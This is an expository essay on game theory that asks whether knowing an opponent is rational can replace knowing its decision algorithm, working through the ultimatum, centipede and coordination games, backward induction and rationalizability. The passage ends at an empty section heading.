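# Whether "it is a rational agent" can replace a full description of an opponent's algorithm in a game

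## The question and the games that test it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. For example, the profits of two competing shopkeepers depend on both of their prices, so neither can pick a good price without some idea of what the other will do. Problems in game theory usually give each player's utility for each possible outcome, which is a number for how much the player likes it, and state that every player is rational. A rational player, in the usual sense, chooses whatever maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the player thinks each one is. The problems typically don't specify what the opponent believes or what algorithm it uses to decide. Game theorists and philosophers disagree about whether knowing that the opponent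 is rational can make up for this missing information.

### An exchange from 2010

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued over this question in the comments under *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous AlephNeil. The post explained updateless decision theory, a proposal by another member, Wei Dai, in which an agent chooses one plan for all situations in advance instead of choosing each act as information comes in. AlephNeil contrasted this with a recipe called "naive decision theory", in which an agent starts with prior probabilities, updates them on the data, computes the expected utility of every available action, and takes the action with the highest. AlephNeil claimed that this recipe, read literally, covers only games with a single player who acts once.

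One commenter objected that the recipe was just standard decision theory, which should already handle several actors. AlephNeil answered with an example in which a second player acts after the first. Player 1 cannot compute the expected utility of any move without some idea of what Player 2 will do. Player 1 can use the recipe to find Player 2's best move and work backwards if Player 2 sees Player 1's move. If Player 2 does not see it, Player 2 needs probabilities that depend on Player 1's strategy, which has not been worked out yet.

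The commenter was not persuaded and replied that Player 2 is part of Player 1's environment, so Player 1 should predict Player 2 as it predicts everything else, from its model of how the world behaves. AlephNeil, who stated the problem most clearly, responded that we typically aren't told how Player 2 thinks. We are given only a utility function, so our model of Player 2 is "here is a rational actor who likes these outcomes this much." To predict anything from that model, we have to solve Player 2's decision problem. Player 1 therefore needs a decision theory for Player 2, possibly a different one, before it can use the recipe.

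The two then more or less agreed. The commenter pointed out that agents may know even less about other parts of the world and still have to act, so this did not look like a fault in conventional decision theory. AlephNeil accepted that and said the claim was only about what the bare recipe cannot do. The concession is fair, but the original difficulty remains. A farmer unsure about rain can estimate its probability from past weather. Calling an opponent "rational" is also supposed to give a player information, but the player can use it only by solving a problem of the same kind as its own.

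The post had avoided the difficulty by treating all other players as "robots", whose behavior one tries to work out from their source code alone. AlephNeil called this taking the physical stance. The alternative, the intentional stance, is to put oneself in the other player's place, with its goals, and ask what would be rational. A player taking the physical stance uses a full description of the opponent's algorithm. Under the intentional stance, "it is a rational agent" can replace that description, but only if the question "what would be rational here?" has an answer that a player can find.

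### Five games

Whether "it is a rational agent" can replace a full description of an opponent's algorithm varies from game to game. In all five games below, the players know the rules and both players' payoffs. A payoff is the utility a player gets from an outcome. Where payoffs are in dollars, a player's utility is the amount of money it receives.

In the **ultimatum game**, one player, the proposer, has $10 and offers the other, the responder, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. The responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing. Assuming rationality determines the outcome under one reading of "rational" but not under another.

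In the **demand game**, two players each name a number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's number. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it named; otherwise both receive nothing. For example, players that name 6 and 4 receive those amounts, but if the second player names 5 instead, both receive nothing.

**The Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, again without seeing the other's choice. In AlephNeil's version, from *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $11 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets $9 less than if both had cooperated.

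In a coordination game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they choose up and left or down and right, and 0 otherwise. Neither cares which of the two good combinations they reach.

In **matching pennies**, two players show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The players' interests are exactly opposed, and a player will lose if the opponent can predict their choice.

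In all of these games except the ultimatum game, the moves are what game theorists call simultaneous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the term refers more to what the players know than to when they move. Bob may choose an hour after Ann, and the game stays the same as long as he has not learned what she did.

### Terms

A *strategy* is a plan for what a player does in every situation it could face in the game. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's strategy is just an offer. The responder's strategy is a list of eleven answers, one for each possible offer, including those the proposer never makes. "Accept $3 or more and reject anything less" is one of the 2,048 (2^11) possible lists. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to a player's options, such as heads 60% of the time and tails 40%.

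A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent's strategy, or given a belief about the opponent. Against the responder who accepts $3 or more, the proposer's best response is to offer $3 and keep $7.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Ann choosing up and Bob choosing left is an example, since either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. Down and right is another, for the same reason. Nash equilibrium is the best known solution concept, a rule that picks out a set of outcomes for each game. Some people use these rules to advise players, and others use them to predict what players will do. Neither use helps Ann in the coordination game, because up and down are each part of an equilibrium, and telling her to "play your part in an equilibrium" doesn't tell her which to choose.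 Problems of this sort led game theorists first to add criteria that would discard some equilibria, and then, from the 1980s, to build epistemic game theory, which studies how players' beliefs and rationality shape their choices.

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Each knows that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows this, because she might be clean herself, in which case the other sees no mud. If a parent now says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, neither child learns a new fact about the mud, yet each can soon work out that she is muddy. She can reason, "If I were clean, the other child would have known at once that she was muddy, and she didn't." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Common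 Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, concludes that a public statement can change what people do even when every listener already knew its content. So "the opponent is rational" and "it is common knowledge that the opponent is rational" are different pieces of information.

A *decision procedure* is the algorithm that turns a player's information into a move. Two procedures can produce different moves from the same payoffs and facts. AlephNeil put numbers on a standard example, in which a selfish traveller stuck in the desert meets a driver who is very good at predicting people. The driver gives a lift only to someone who will pay on arrival. Staying in the desert is worth 0, a ride is worth 10, and paying afterwards costs 1. One procedure waits until the traveller is in town, compares the remaining options (9 for paying and 10 for walking off), and walks off. The driver predicts this,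 so a traveller who uses this procedure never gets the lift. Another procedure compares whole plans from the outset (9 for paying and 0 for not paying), and pays. Both procedures maximize expected utility, the first over acts and the second over plans.

### What it is to play well

People call a move "good" either because it does best against a particular opponent or because it guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. Only the first sense depends on who the opponent is.

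In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match. If she shows heads and tails with equal probability, her average result is 0 whatever the other player does, so she needs no information about him. If she learns that he shows heads 60% of the time, she does better by always showing heads, which wins three rounds in five and gains her 0.2 a round on average. But always showing heads is riskier, because she can lose every round if she is wrong about him or he notices.

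Guarantees help less in the other games. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma secures $1. In the coordination game, Ann can secure an average of one half by tossing a fair coin, which is half of what she would get if she knew Bob's choice. The proposer in the ultimatum game can guarantee nothing above zero, because the responder can reject any offer. The same is true in the demand game, where an opponent who demands 10 leaves the other player with nothing. A player who wants more than zero in those two games has to rely on predicting the opponent, so an incomplete description of the opponent does the most harm there.

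### How much a player might know about the opponent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things that players can be unsure about: the structure of the game, the moves so far, what the other players will do, and what the other players are thinking. The rules above specify the structure, which leaves the opponent's thinking and its move. A player can know more or less about these. The table shows what Ann could know about Bob in the coordination game, and each row down to the program adds information to the row above it.

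| What Ann learns about Bob | Example | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| His payoffs | He gets 1 for up with left or down with right, otherwise 0 | Whether he acts on them |
| That he is rational | He maximizes expected utility given his beliefs | What he expects her to do |
| That rationality is common knowledge | Both are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on | Which of the two good combinations he expects |
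| His beliefs | He thinks she will choose up with probability 0.7 | How he gets from beliefs to a choice |
| His decision theory | He judges an act by what it causes | Whether he applies the theory correctly |
| His program | The code that turns his information into a move | Its output, until she runs or analyses the code |
| His actual move | Left | Nothing that bears on her choice |

Game theorists often treat a player's payoffs and its rationality as one piece of information. In a Bayesian game, the standard model for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, they usually assume that every player chooses optimally and is certain that the others do too. Epistemic game theory drops that assumption, so Ann can know what Bob wants and still doubt that he will choose optimally.

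If Bob assigns a probability of 0.7 to up, left is worth 0.7 to him and right is worth 0.3, so a rational Bob goes left. But his decision theory also matters when he treats his own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, it allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players think their decisions are correlated closely enough, while standard game theory counts cooperation there as irrational. Someone told only that the opponent is "rational" would have to know which of these standards the speaker meant.

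All this information is useful to Ann only as far as it helps her work out the last row. Kadane and Larkey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1982 that in a game that happens once, a player needs only an opinion about the opponent's behaviour and can average out the rest. Once Ann knows that Bob has gone left, she chooses up, whatever his reasons.

The ultimatum game is more complicated because the responder's move depends on the offer. A proposer who learns that the responder rejected $2 from somebody else knows the response to only one of the eleven possible offers. To choose the best offer, the proposer needs to know how the responder would answer offers that the proposer may never make. The responder's program determines all these answers, but a proposer who has the code may still be unsure what it outputs, which researchers call logical uncertainty.

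## The view that rationality is enough

The classical view in game theory is that players need to know only one another's payoffs and that everyone is rational. On this view, the proposer in the ultimatum game doesn't need the responder's code, because it can work out how a rational responder would answer each of the eleven offers. Textbooks usually build this view into the definition of a game. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) lists the standard assumptions that each player aims to maximize its payoff and that the players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality.

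### Nash's argument

John Nash gave the best known argument for this view in his 1950 doctoral thesis. He argued that a rational prediction about rational players must be unique, that the players must be able to work it out for themselves, and that knowing it must not give any of them a reason to act differently.

Suppose a theorist predicts that two rational players of the demand game will each name 6. The players can work this out too, so each expects the other to name 6. The prediction then fails, because each would rather name 4 and get $4 than name 6 and get nothing. A prediction that each will name 5 holds up, because a player who expects the other to name 5 gets less by naming a smaller number and nothing by naming a larger one. The predictions that hold up in this way are the Nash equilibria.

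*Rational Choice* (Sugden 1991), a survey of work in economics and philosophy, gives a version of this view that starts from common knowledge of rationality. Suppose a theorist can prove that Ann must choose one particular strategy and Bob another. Ann has the same premises as the theorist, so she can prove what Bob will do, and she chooses a best response to it. Bob does the same. Their strategies are therefore best responses to each other.

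As Sugden points out, this only shows that *if* a game has a unique rational solution, that solution is a Nash equilibrium. It does not show that such a solution exists, even in games with a single equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show heads half the time. But a player who expects this of her opponent averages 0 whatever she does, so she has no reason to prefer showing heads half the time.

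In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick out exactly one equilibrium in every game. They used Harsanyi's tracing procedure, in which players start with probabilities for each other's strategies and revise them step by step. Both the starting probabilities and the rules for revising them are common knowledge. If the process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. If all rational players had to reason like this, knowing that an opponent is rational would be enough to predict its move in any game.

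Sugden objects that Harsanyi never really showed that a rational player must follow this procedure, and that the starting probabilities need their own justification. A player who is told only that the opponent is rational would therefore also have to know that the opponent uses the tracing procedure before she could use it to predict the opponent's play, and that is a fact about the opponent's algorithm.

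A method that uses only payoffs also achieves little in the coordination game. Swapping the labels "up" and "down" and the labels "left" and "right" leaves the game unchanged, so the method gives no reason to prefer up and left to down and right. The only equilibrium that treats these two pairs alike has Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, which earns Ann no more than she can guarantee herself. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) conclude in *Epistemic Game Theory* that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium play.

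The classical view is more convincing for particular games. In some of them, a player can find a good move if she knows the opponent's payoffs and knows that the opponent is rational. In a few, she doesn't even need to know that the opponent is rational.

### Games where the opponent's rationality doesn't matter

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the dominant option, meaning that it pays more whatever the opponent does. A player who takes the opponent's choice as independent of her own should defect whether the opponent is rational, confused or tossing a coin. If she learns that the opponent is rational, she can infer that she will probably get $1 rather than $11, but she should still defect.

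Some people argue that the players should cooperate because they are in identical positions, so they will choose alike, and both do better if both cooperate. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, reply that this confuses a conclusion with an assumption. The players choose alike because each does the rational thing, which on the standard account is to defect. A player who considers cooperating is considering a departure from rational play, and she can't assume that her opponent would make the same departure. This reply assumes that an act should be judged by what it causes, which evidential decision theorists don't accept.

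A player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, also doesn't need to trust the opponent. In one version of matching pennies, Ann wins 2 from Bob if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. If she shows heads 40% of the time, her average gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 when Bob shows heads and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 when he shows tails. No other mixture guarantees her as much. A strategy that makes a player's worst case as good as possible is called a *maximin* strategy.

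Bob can also keep Ann's average gain down to 0.2 by showing heads 40% of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game where the players can randomize, the highest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit it. This amount is the *value* of the game.

Ann's maximin strategy earns her the value of the game against anyone but, as in ordinary matching pennies, she could do better against a Bob who shows heads too often or too rarely. Learning that Bob is rational would not rule out such mistakes, because a rational Bob who wrongly expects her to show tails will show heads every time. To rule them out, she would also have to know something about his beliefs.

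### Games that need one step of trust

The opponent's rationality does matter in the next game. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right without seeing Row's choice. Up gives Row 3 if Column plays Left and 0 if Column plays Right. Down gives Row 2 either way. Column always gets more from Left than from Right.

Left is Column's dominant option, but Row has no dominant option. If Row is sure that Column is rational, she expects Left and plays Up. If she isn't sure, her choice depends on the probability *p* that Column plays Left. Up is worth 3*p* to her and Down is worth 2, so she should play Up only if *p* is above 2/3.

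How sure Row must be that Column is rational also depends on what she thinks an irrational Column would do. If an irrational Column would always play Right, she has to be more than two-thirds sure that Column is rational. If an irrational Column would pick at random, more than one-third is enough, because an irrational Column would still play Left half the time. The payoffs matter as well. If Down gave her 2.97 instead of 2, Row would need Left to have a probability above 99%. So the same information about Column can be enough to act on in one game and not in another, even though Column's own decision is equally easy in both.

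The ultimatum game has the same structure. A responder who wants only money accepts any offer of $1 or more, because refusing leaves them with $0. A proposer who is sure of this offers $1 and keeps $9. If an offer of $5 is certain to be accepted, a less confident proposer does better on average by offering $1 only when the probability that the responder accepts it is above 5/9. Some responders refuse low offers on principle, and Apt and Simon note that in experiments people often don't play an equilibrium of this game.

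The standard solution doesn't settle what happens when the proposer offers $0. The responder gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects, so both answers are rational. The proposer's best offer is $0 if the responder would accept it and $1 otherwise. If the proposer is unsure, it should offer $0 only if it thinks the responder is more than 90% likely to accept, since a 90% chance of $10 is worth $9, which is what it keeps by offering $1. Assuming rationality therefore narrows the offer to either $0 or $1.

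### Being rational about offers that never come

The argument for the $1 offer assumes more than rationality in the ordinary sense. Suppose the responder is certain that it will be offered $5. It could plan to accept every positive offer, or only offers of $5 or more. It expects to earn $5 under either plan, so a responder that plans to refuse $1 is still maximizing expected utility.

Now suppose the proposer knows about the plan. Its best offer is then $5, so they split the money evenly. Both players are rational by the ordinary standard, both have correct beliefs, and all of this can be common knowledge between them.

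The same can happen with any other division. Apt and Simon work out the game's Nash equilibria, using percentages instead of dollars. In nearly all of them, the proposer makes some offer, and the responder accepts it but would refuse anything lower. With $10 to divide in whole dollars, there are more than 2,000 such pairs of strategies, counting strategies as different even if they differ only in the responses to offers the proposer doesn't make. In the most extreme pair, the proposer hands over all $10 because the responder plans to refuse anything less.

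To get from here to the $1 offer, we have to assume that the responder is *sequentially rational*, meaning that it would choose rationally at every point where it might have to move, including points it didn't expect to reach. Such a responder would accept $1 if offered it. Selten used this idea to introduce the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium both in the whole game and in what is left of it from any point on. A plan to refuse $1 fails this test, and game theorists call it a non-credible threat. Only two equilibria pass. In one, the responder accepts every offer and the proposer offers $0. In the other, the responder accepts every offer except $0 and the proposer offers $1.

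How the responder treats surprising offers matters so much because the proposer is deciding whether to offer less than the responder expects. A responder who expects $5 and gets $5 will accept it whether they choose a whole plan at the start or choose at each point as it comes. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, these two ways of choosing lead to the same sequence of choices for anyone who remembers their own past moves.

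The standard solution also follows if we assume that the responder is cautious, meaning that it gives every offer at least a small probability. If it thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of being offered $1, planning to refuse that offer costs it a tenth of a cent on average, which is enough to make the plan irrational. Game theorists call the plan to refuse *weakly dominated*, because another plan does at least as well against every offer and better against some.

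Dekel and Gul favour a solution concept that uses this idea. It removes every weakly dominated strategy once, then repeatedly removes every strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. In the ultimatum game, the first step removes every responder plan that refuses a positive offer. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $9 for certain, so every offer of $2 or more is worse, and only $0 and $1 remain. Dekel and Gul show that this procedure gives the strategies that players can choose in a game with successive moves when rationality is common certainty. This means that everyone gives probability 1 to the players being rational, everyone gives probability 1 to everyone doing so, and so on.

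### Backward induction

The reasoning in the ultimatum game works back from the last move to the first, which game theorists call *backward induction*. Apt and Simon present it as an algorithm. It takes a point in the game where every available move ends the game, finds the best move for the player whose turn it is, and replaces the point with the result of that move. This shortens the game, and the algorithm repeats these steps until no moves are left. When a player is indifferent between two moves, the algorithm can pick either, and the different picks produce exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. If there are no such ties, there is only one equilibrium.

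The best-known test of backward induction is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a short version described by Sugden, Ann can stop the game at once, in which case nobody gets anything, or pay a bank £1 to give Bob £10. If she pays, Bob can stop, or pay £1 to have the bank give Ann £10. If he pays, Ann can stop, or pay another £1 to have the bank give Bob another £10. The game ends after that choice.

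| How the game ends | Ann's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | £0 | £0 |
| Bob stops | −£1 | £10 |
| Ann stops at her second move | £9 | £9 |
| Nobody stops | £8 | £19 |

At her second move Ann prefers £9 to £8, so she would stop. Bob can foresee this, and he prefers £10 now to £9 later, so he would stop too. Ann can foresee that, and she prefers £0 to losing £1, so she stops at her first move. Both players get nothing, although they could have got £9 each. The first player also stops immediately in longer versions. In the six-move version that Apt and Simon discuss, the players get 1 and 0, although they would get 6 and 5 if both continued to the end. Some critics take this as a reason to doubt subgame perfection as a guide to what players should do.

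Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge and every player sees all earlier moves. The theorem covers games without relevant ties, in which a player is never indifferent between two endings still possible when it moves.

Aumann's model, as Apt and Simon explain it, consists of a set of possible states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player can only narrow down the actual state to a group of states, and its own strategy is the same in all of them because it knows its own plan. A player is rational at some point in the game if it doesn't know of another strategy that would give it a higher payoff from there on. Aumann calls a player *substantively rational* if it is rational at every point, even points it knows nobody will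 reach, and he assumes it is common knowledge that all players are.

In the short centipede game, the proof follows the steps above. Ann is rational at her second move, so her strategy is to stop there. Bob knows this, so he knows he would do better by stopping at his move, and that is his strategy. Ann knows this, so she stops at once.

### What a surprising move would show

Several game theorists and philosophers think this reasoning is flawed. Ann stops because of what Bob would do if she continued. But Bob was sure that a rational Ann would stop. If she continues, he has to explain a move he had ruled out, and his explanation may change what he expects her to do next.

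According to Sugden, Bob could explain Ann's move by concluding that she is irrational, that she thinks he is irrational, or that she thinks he thinks she is irrational. If he decides that she is irrational, he has to guess whether she will also continue at her second move, and the game's assumptions don't specify how irrational people behave. He should continue if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will, because he gets £19 if she does and £9 if she doesn't, for an average above the £10 he gets by stopping. If Ann expects him to reason like this, she should continue at her first move and collect £9.

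But now Ann's decision to continue looks clever, so it isn't good evidence that she is irrational. If Bob realizes this, he should expect her to stop at her second move, so he should stop now, which means that continuing was a mistake after all. The reasoning then repeats, and the assumption that both players are rational doesn't determine which conclusion Bob should accept.

Sugden accepts that the proof contains no contradiction. The statement "if Bob's turn comes, he will stop" is true in the way any "if" statement is true when its first part is false. But this doesn't help Ann, who wants to know what would happen if she continued. He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is not possible in some games.

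Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, makes a similar criticism. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what they think would happen if they left it. Leaving would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when deciding how to respond. A model of the players must therefore cover irrational as well as rational behaviour. Binmore complains that Aumann's definition of rationality doesn't compare an action with what would have happened otherwise. In Aumann's model, Ann's choice to stop is rational as long as she doesn't *know* that continuing would pay more, even if she has no reason to think it would pay less.

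Binmore also describes a second equilibrium of a three-move centipede game. The first player stops at once, as before, but the second player would continue with probability 1/3 if given the chance. This is just enough to make the first player indifferent, so continuing would be equally rational. With Sugden's payoffs, a 10% chance that Bob continues has the same effect. If Ann continued, she would lose £1 nine times in ten and gain £9 the other time, which averages zero.

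The philosopher Robert Stalnaker reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Aumann's directly. According to Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated the theorem at a 1998 conference round table that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it doesn't. They were apparently using the same definitions, and both theorems are correct.

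Halpern traces the disagreement to the phrase "if the player were to reach this point, the player would be rational there." On Aumann's reading, Bob keeps his initial expectations about Ann's later moves even if she were to surprise him. On Stalnaker's reading, Bob may change his mind about her after the surprise, so continuing can be rational for him given his new opinion.

Philip Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath found similar results for players who are certain of one another's rationality but can be wrong. *Backward Induction* (2006) explains why Ben-Porath's result differs from Aumann's. Aumann assumes that players *know* the others are rational, so it must be true, while Ben-Porath assumes only that they assign it probability 1. Aumann also requires rationality in every part of the game, while Ben-Porath requires it at the start but not after an unexpected move.

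Applying Dekel and Gul's procedure to the short centipede game shows the effect. The first step removes Ann's plan to continue twice, because continuing once and then stopping is never worse and sometimes better. It doesn't remove Bob's plan to continue, which is better for him than stopping if Ann continues twice. Once Ann's plan is removed, Bob can no longer gain by continuing. But if Ann stops at her first move, he gets £0 with either plan, so continuing is not worse in every case and survives the second step. Ann's plan to continue once also survives. The procedure therefore allows Ann to stop immediately, but also allows both players to finish with £9 each. In the ultimatum game, the same procedure left only $0 and $1.

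### Aumann's reply

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, says that the argument from surprising moves is unsound and gives a proof that avoids it. The proof assumes only that it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Aumann calls choosing this way *material rationality*. The proof doesn't assume anything about whether a player would act rationally at a point that nobody reaches.

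The proof starts from the last point that play could reach. Suppose it is Ann's second move. She would stop there, and Bob, one move earlier, would know that continuing would get him £9 instead of the £10 he could have by stopping. A rational Bob wouldn't have continued, so play can't get that far. Suppose instead that the last point is Bob's move. Then Ann continued knowing that she would lose £1, which is also irrational. So she must stop at her first move. Aumann stresses that this proof is based on what happens before a given point, whereas ordinary backward induction is based on what would happen after it.

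Broome and Rabinowicz (1999) also defend the classical answer in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*. They argue that backward induction is valid in centipede games and that the game ends at the first move. Binmore reports that Aumann thinks the result seems so strange because people don't appreciate how strong the assumption of common knowledge is. On this view, if Ann continues, she has shown that rationality wasn't common knowledge, and the theorem no longer applies.

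This answers the charge that the theorem is inconsistent, but it is less helpful to Ann. She wants to compare stopping with continuing, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens if she continues. Aumann also says that the players can base their choices on probabilities but must be absolutely certain of one another's rationality. In the short centipede game, a 10% chance that Bob will continue is enough to make Ann indifferent. For a player with doubts, "rationality is common knowledge" is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of what Bob would do.

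One way to repair backward induction is to change what the players believe about each other. *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2013) builds on work by Andrés Perea, who based backward induction on common belief in *future* rationality. Under this assumption, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, whatever has happened so far. If Ann continues, Bob treats it as a slip unrelated to her next move, and he stops. This gives the classical answer, but only because it adds a rule for how Bob interprets mistakes. Even if Ann is told that Bob is rational, she still has to find out whether he follows that rule.

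### Why the ultimatum game mostly escapes

A surprising move causes trouble only if somebody's best response depends on how they explain it. In Pacuit and Roy's three-move example, Bob gets 6 if he stops and 5 or 6 if he continues, depending on what Ann does next. Ann's first move may well puzzle him, but he can't gain by continuing, whatever he concludes about her. In Sugden's version, he could gain £9 by continuing, so his opinion of Ann matters.

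In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last, so it doesn't need to predict any further move by the proposer. Suppose it was certain of getting $5 and is offered $1. It may conclude that the proposer is irrational or takes it for a fool. Either way, its only options are to take the $1 or get nothing, so a responder who wants only money accepts.

*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1994) proves a theorem that fits this explanation. Backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later points in the game, but not at earlier ones. The proposer must know that the responder will answer rationally, but the responder moves last and doesn't need to know anything about the proposer's rationality. In the centipede game, by contrast, Bob has to trust Ann to move rationally next, just after she has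 made a move that he thought a rational player would never make.

Aumann's later proof for the centipede game requires players to be rational only at the points they reach, which is not enough in the ultimatum game. If the responder plans to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer therefore offers $5, the responder accepts, which is rational at the only offer it sees. The proposer can count on $1 being accepted only if "rational" also covers how the responder would answer offers that are never made.

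## The view that beliefs must be added to rationality

In epistemic game theory, knowing that an opponent is rational only narrows what it might do. To choose a move, a player also needs a *conjecture*, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible moves. On this view, "it is a rational agent" cannot by itself replace a full description of the opponent's algorithm, but a good enough conjecture can.

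### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

An early dispute over this view took place in the journal *Management Science*. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) started from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability is a particular person's degree of confidence. They argued that a player should therefore assign probabilities to an opponent's moves and choose whatever maximizes her expected utility. They concluded that some standard distinctions then seem unimportant, such as whether a game is zero-sum or has more than two players, but that the distinction between single and repeated play seems more important than usual.

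The commenter who argued with AlephNeil in 2010 held much the same view, treating Player 2 as part of Player 1's environment. Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stated it as a general principle. He held that there is no special concept of rationality for games, and that other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters.

An example adapted from Dekel and Siniscalchi supports this. In a coordination game, Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and both want either up and left or down and right. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to go left or right, and equally likely to expect up or down from her. We can't tell from this whether she considers him rational. She may think he goes left exactly when he expects up, which would be rational, or exactly when he expects down, which would not. But up and down each give her an expected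 payoff of one half in both cases, so her opinion of his rationality doesn't affect her choice.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were discarding the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He regarded solution concepts as mathematical definitions of rational action among players with those expectations. He added that these concepts can help a player form reasonable expectations even when the others aren't completely rational.

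The 1998 article *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* restates the opposing case, which it attributes to Kadane and Larkey. They observed that no standard of Bayesian rationality, here meaning maximizing expected utility, tells a player how to arrive at probabilities for other people's choices. Whether the others are rational, and whether they think she is, are empirical questions.

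Kadane and Larkey's position allows a player to use the opponent's rationality as evidence when she has good reason to believe the opponent is rational. The dispute therefore depends on how much she can learn from this evidence. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed a procedure that can measure how much.

### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

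The procedure starts with all the strategies of both players and removes every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture, since a rational player would never choose it. A player who knows that the opponent is rational gives the removed strategies a probability of zero. Some of her own strategies may have been best responses only to conjectures that she can no longer hold, so the procedure removes those too. It repeats this step until nothing is left to remove. The surviving strategies are called *rationalizable*.

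In the following example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Right always gives Bob 0, and Left gives him at least 1, so the procedure removes Right. Bottom is Ann's best response if she is confident that Bob will choose Right. Once she knows that he won't, Bottom gives her nothing, so the procedure removes it too. It then stops, because Top and Left are best responses to each other, and so are Middle and Centre.

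Harsanyi's complaint is partly justified here. Suppose Ann ignores Bob's payoffs and assigns a probability of one half to Right and one quarter to each of the other two columns. She expects 1 from Top, 1.5 from Middle and 2 from Bottom, so she chooses Bottom, which gives her 0 if Bob is rational. Knowing that Bob is rational would have prevented this mistake, but it isn't enough for her to choose between Top and Middle.

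Bob will not play Right because he is rational, and Ann will not play Bottom because she is rational and knows that Bob is. Further layers of common knowledge, such as Bob knowing that Ann knows he is rational, rule out no other strategies in this game.

A strategy can fail to be a best response even if no single alternative always beats it. Suppose one option yields 1 for certain, a second yields 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 otherwise, and a third yields 3 if the opponent goes right and 0 otherwise. The safe option beats the second if the opponent goes right, and the third if the opponent goes left. But whatever probabilities a player gives to left and right, one of the two risky options has an expected payoff of at least 1.5, so the safe option is never best.

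Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1987) and Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988) proved results that tie this procedure to common knowledge of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them for common belief in rationality, with certainty in place of knowledge. If the players are rational and have this common belief, they choose rationalizable strategies. Conversely, for any game, we can describe possible beliefs for the players under which every combination of rationalizable strategies is consistent with rationality and common belief in it. So if Ann knows only that rationality is common knowledge, she can infer that Bob's strategy is rationalizable, but nothing more about what he will do.

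These results assume, like the argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that each player treats the opponent's choice as independent of her own.

In the demand game, the procedure removes nothing. Naming 6 is a best response to an opponent who names 4, and the same goes for any other pair of numbers that add up to 10. Even naming 0 survives, because a player who is certain that the opponent will name 10 gets nothing whatever she does.

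The procedure also removes nothing in the ultimatum game if "rational" has its ordinary meaning. A rational responder can still plan to refuse offers it is certain it won't get. A proposer can therefore expect it to accept only $7, or only some other amount, and every offer is a best response to some such expectation. If the proposer also knows that the responder is sequentially rational, it still needs a belief only about how likely the responder is to accept $0.

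### A coordination game and matching pennies

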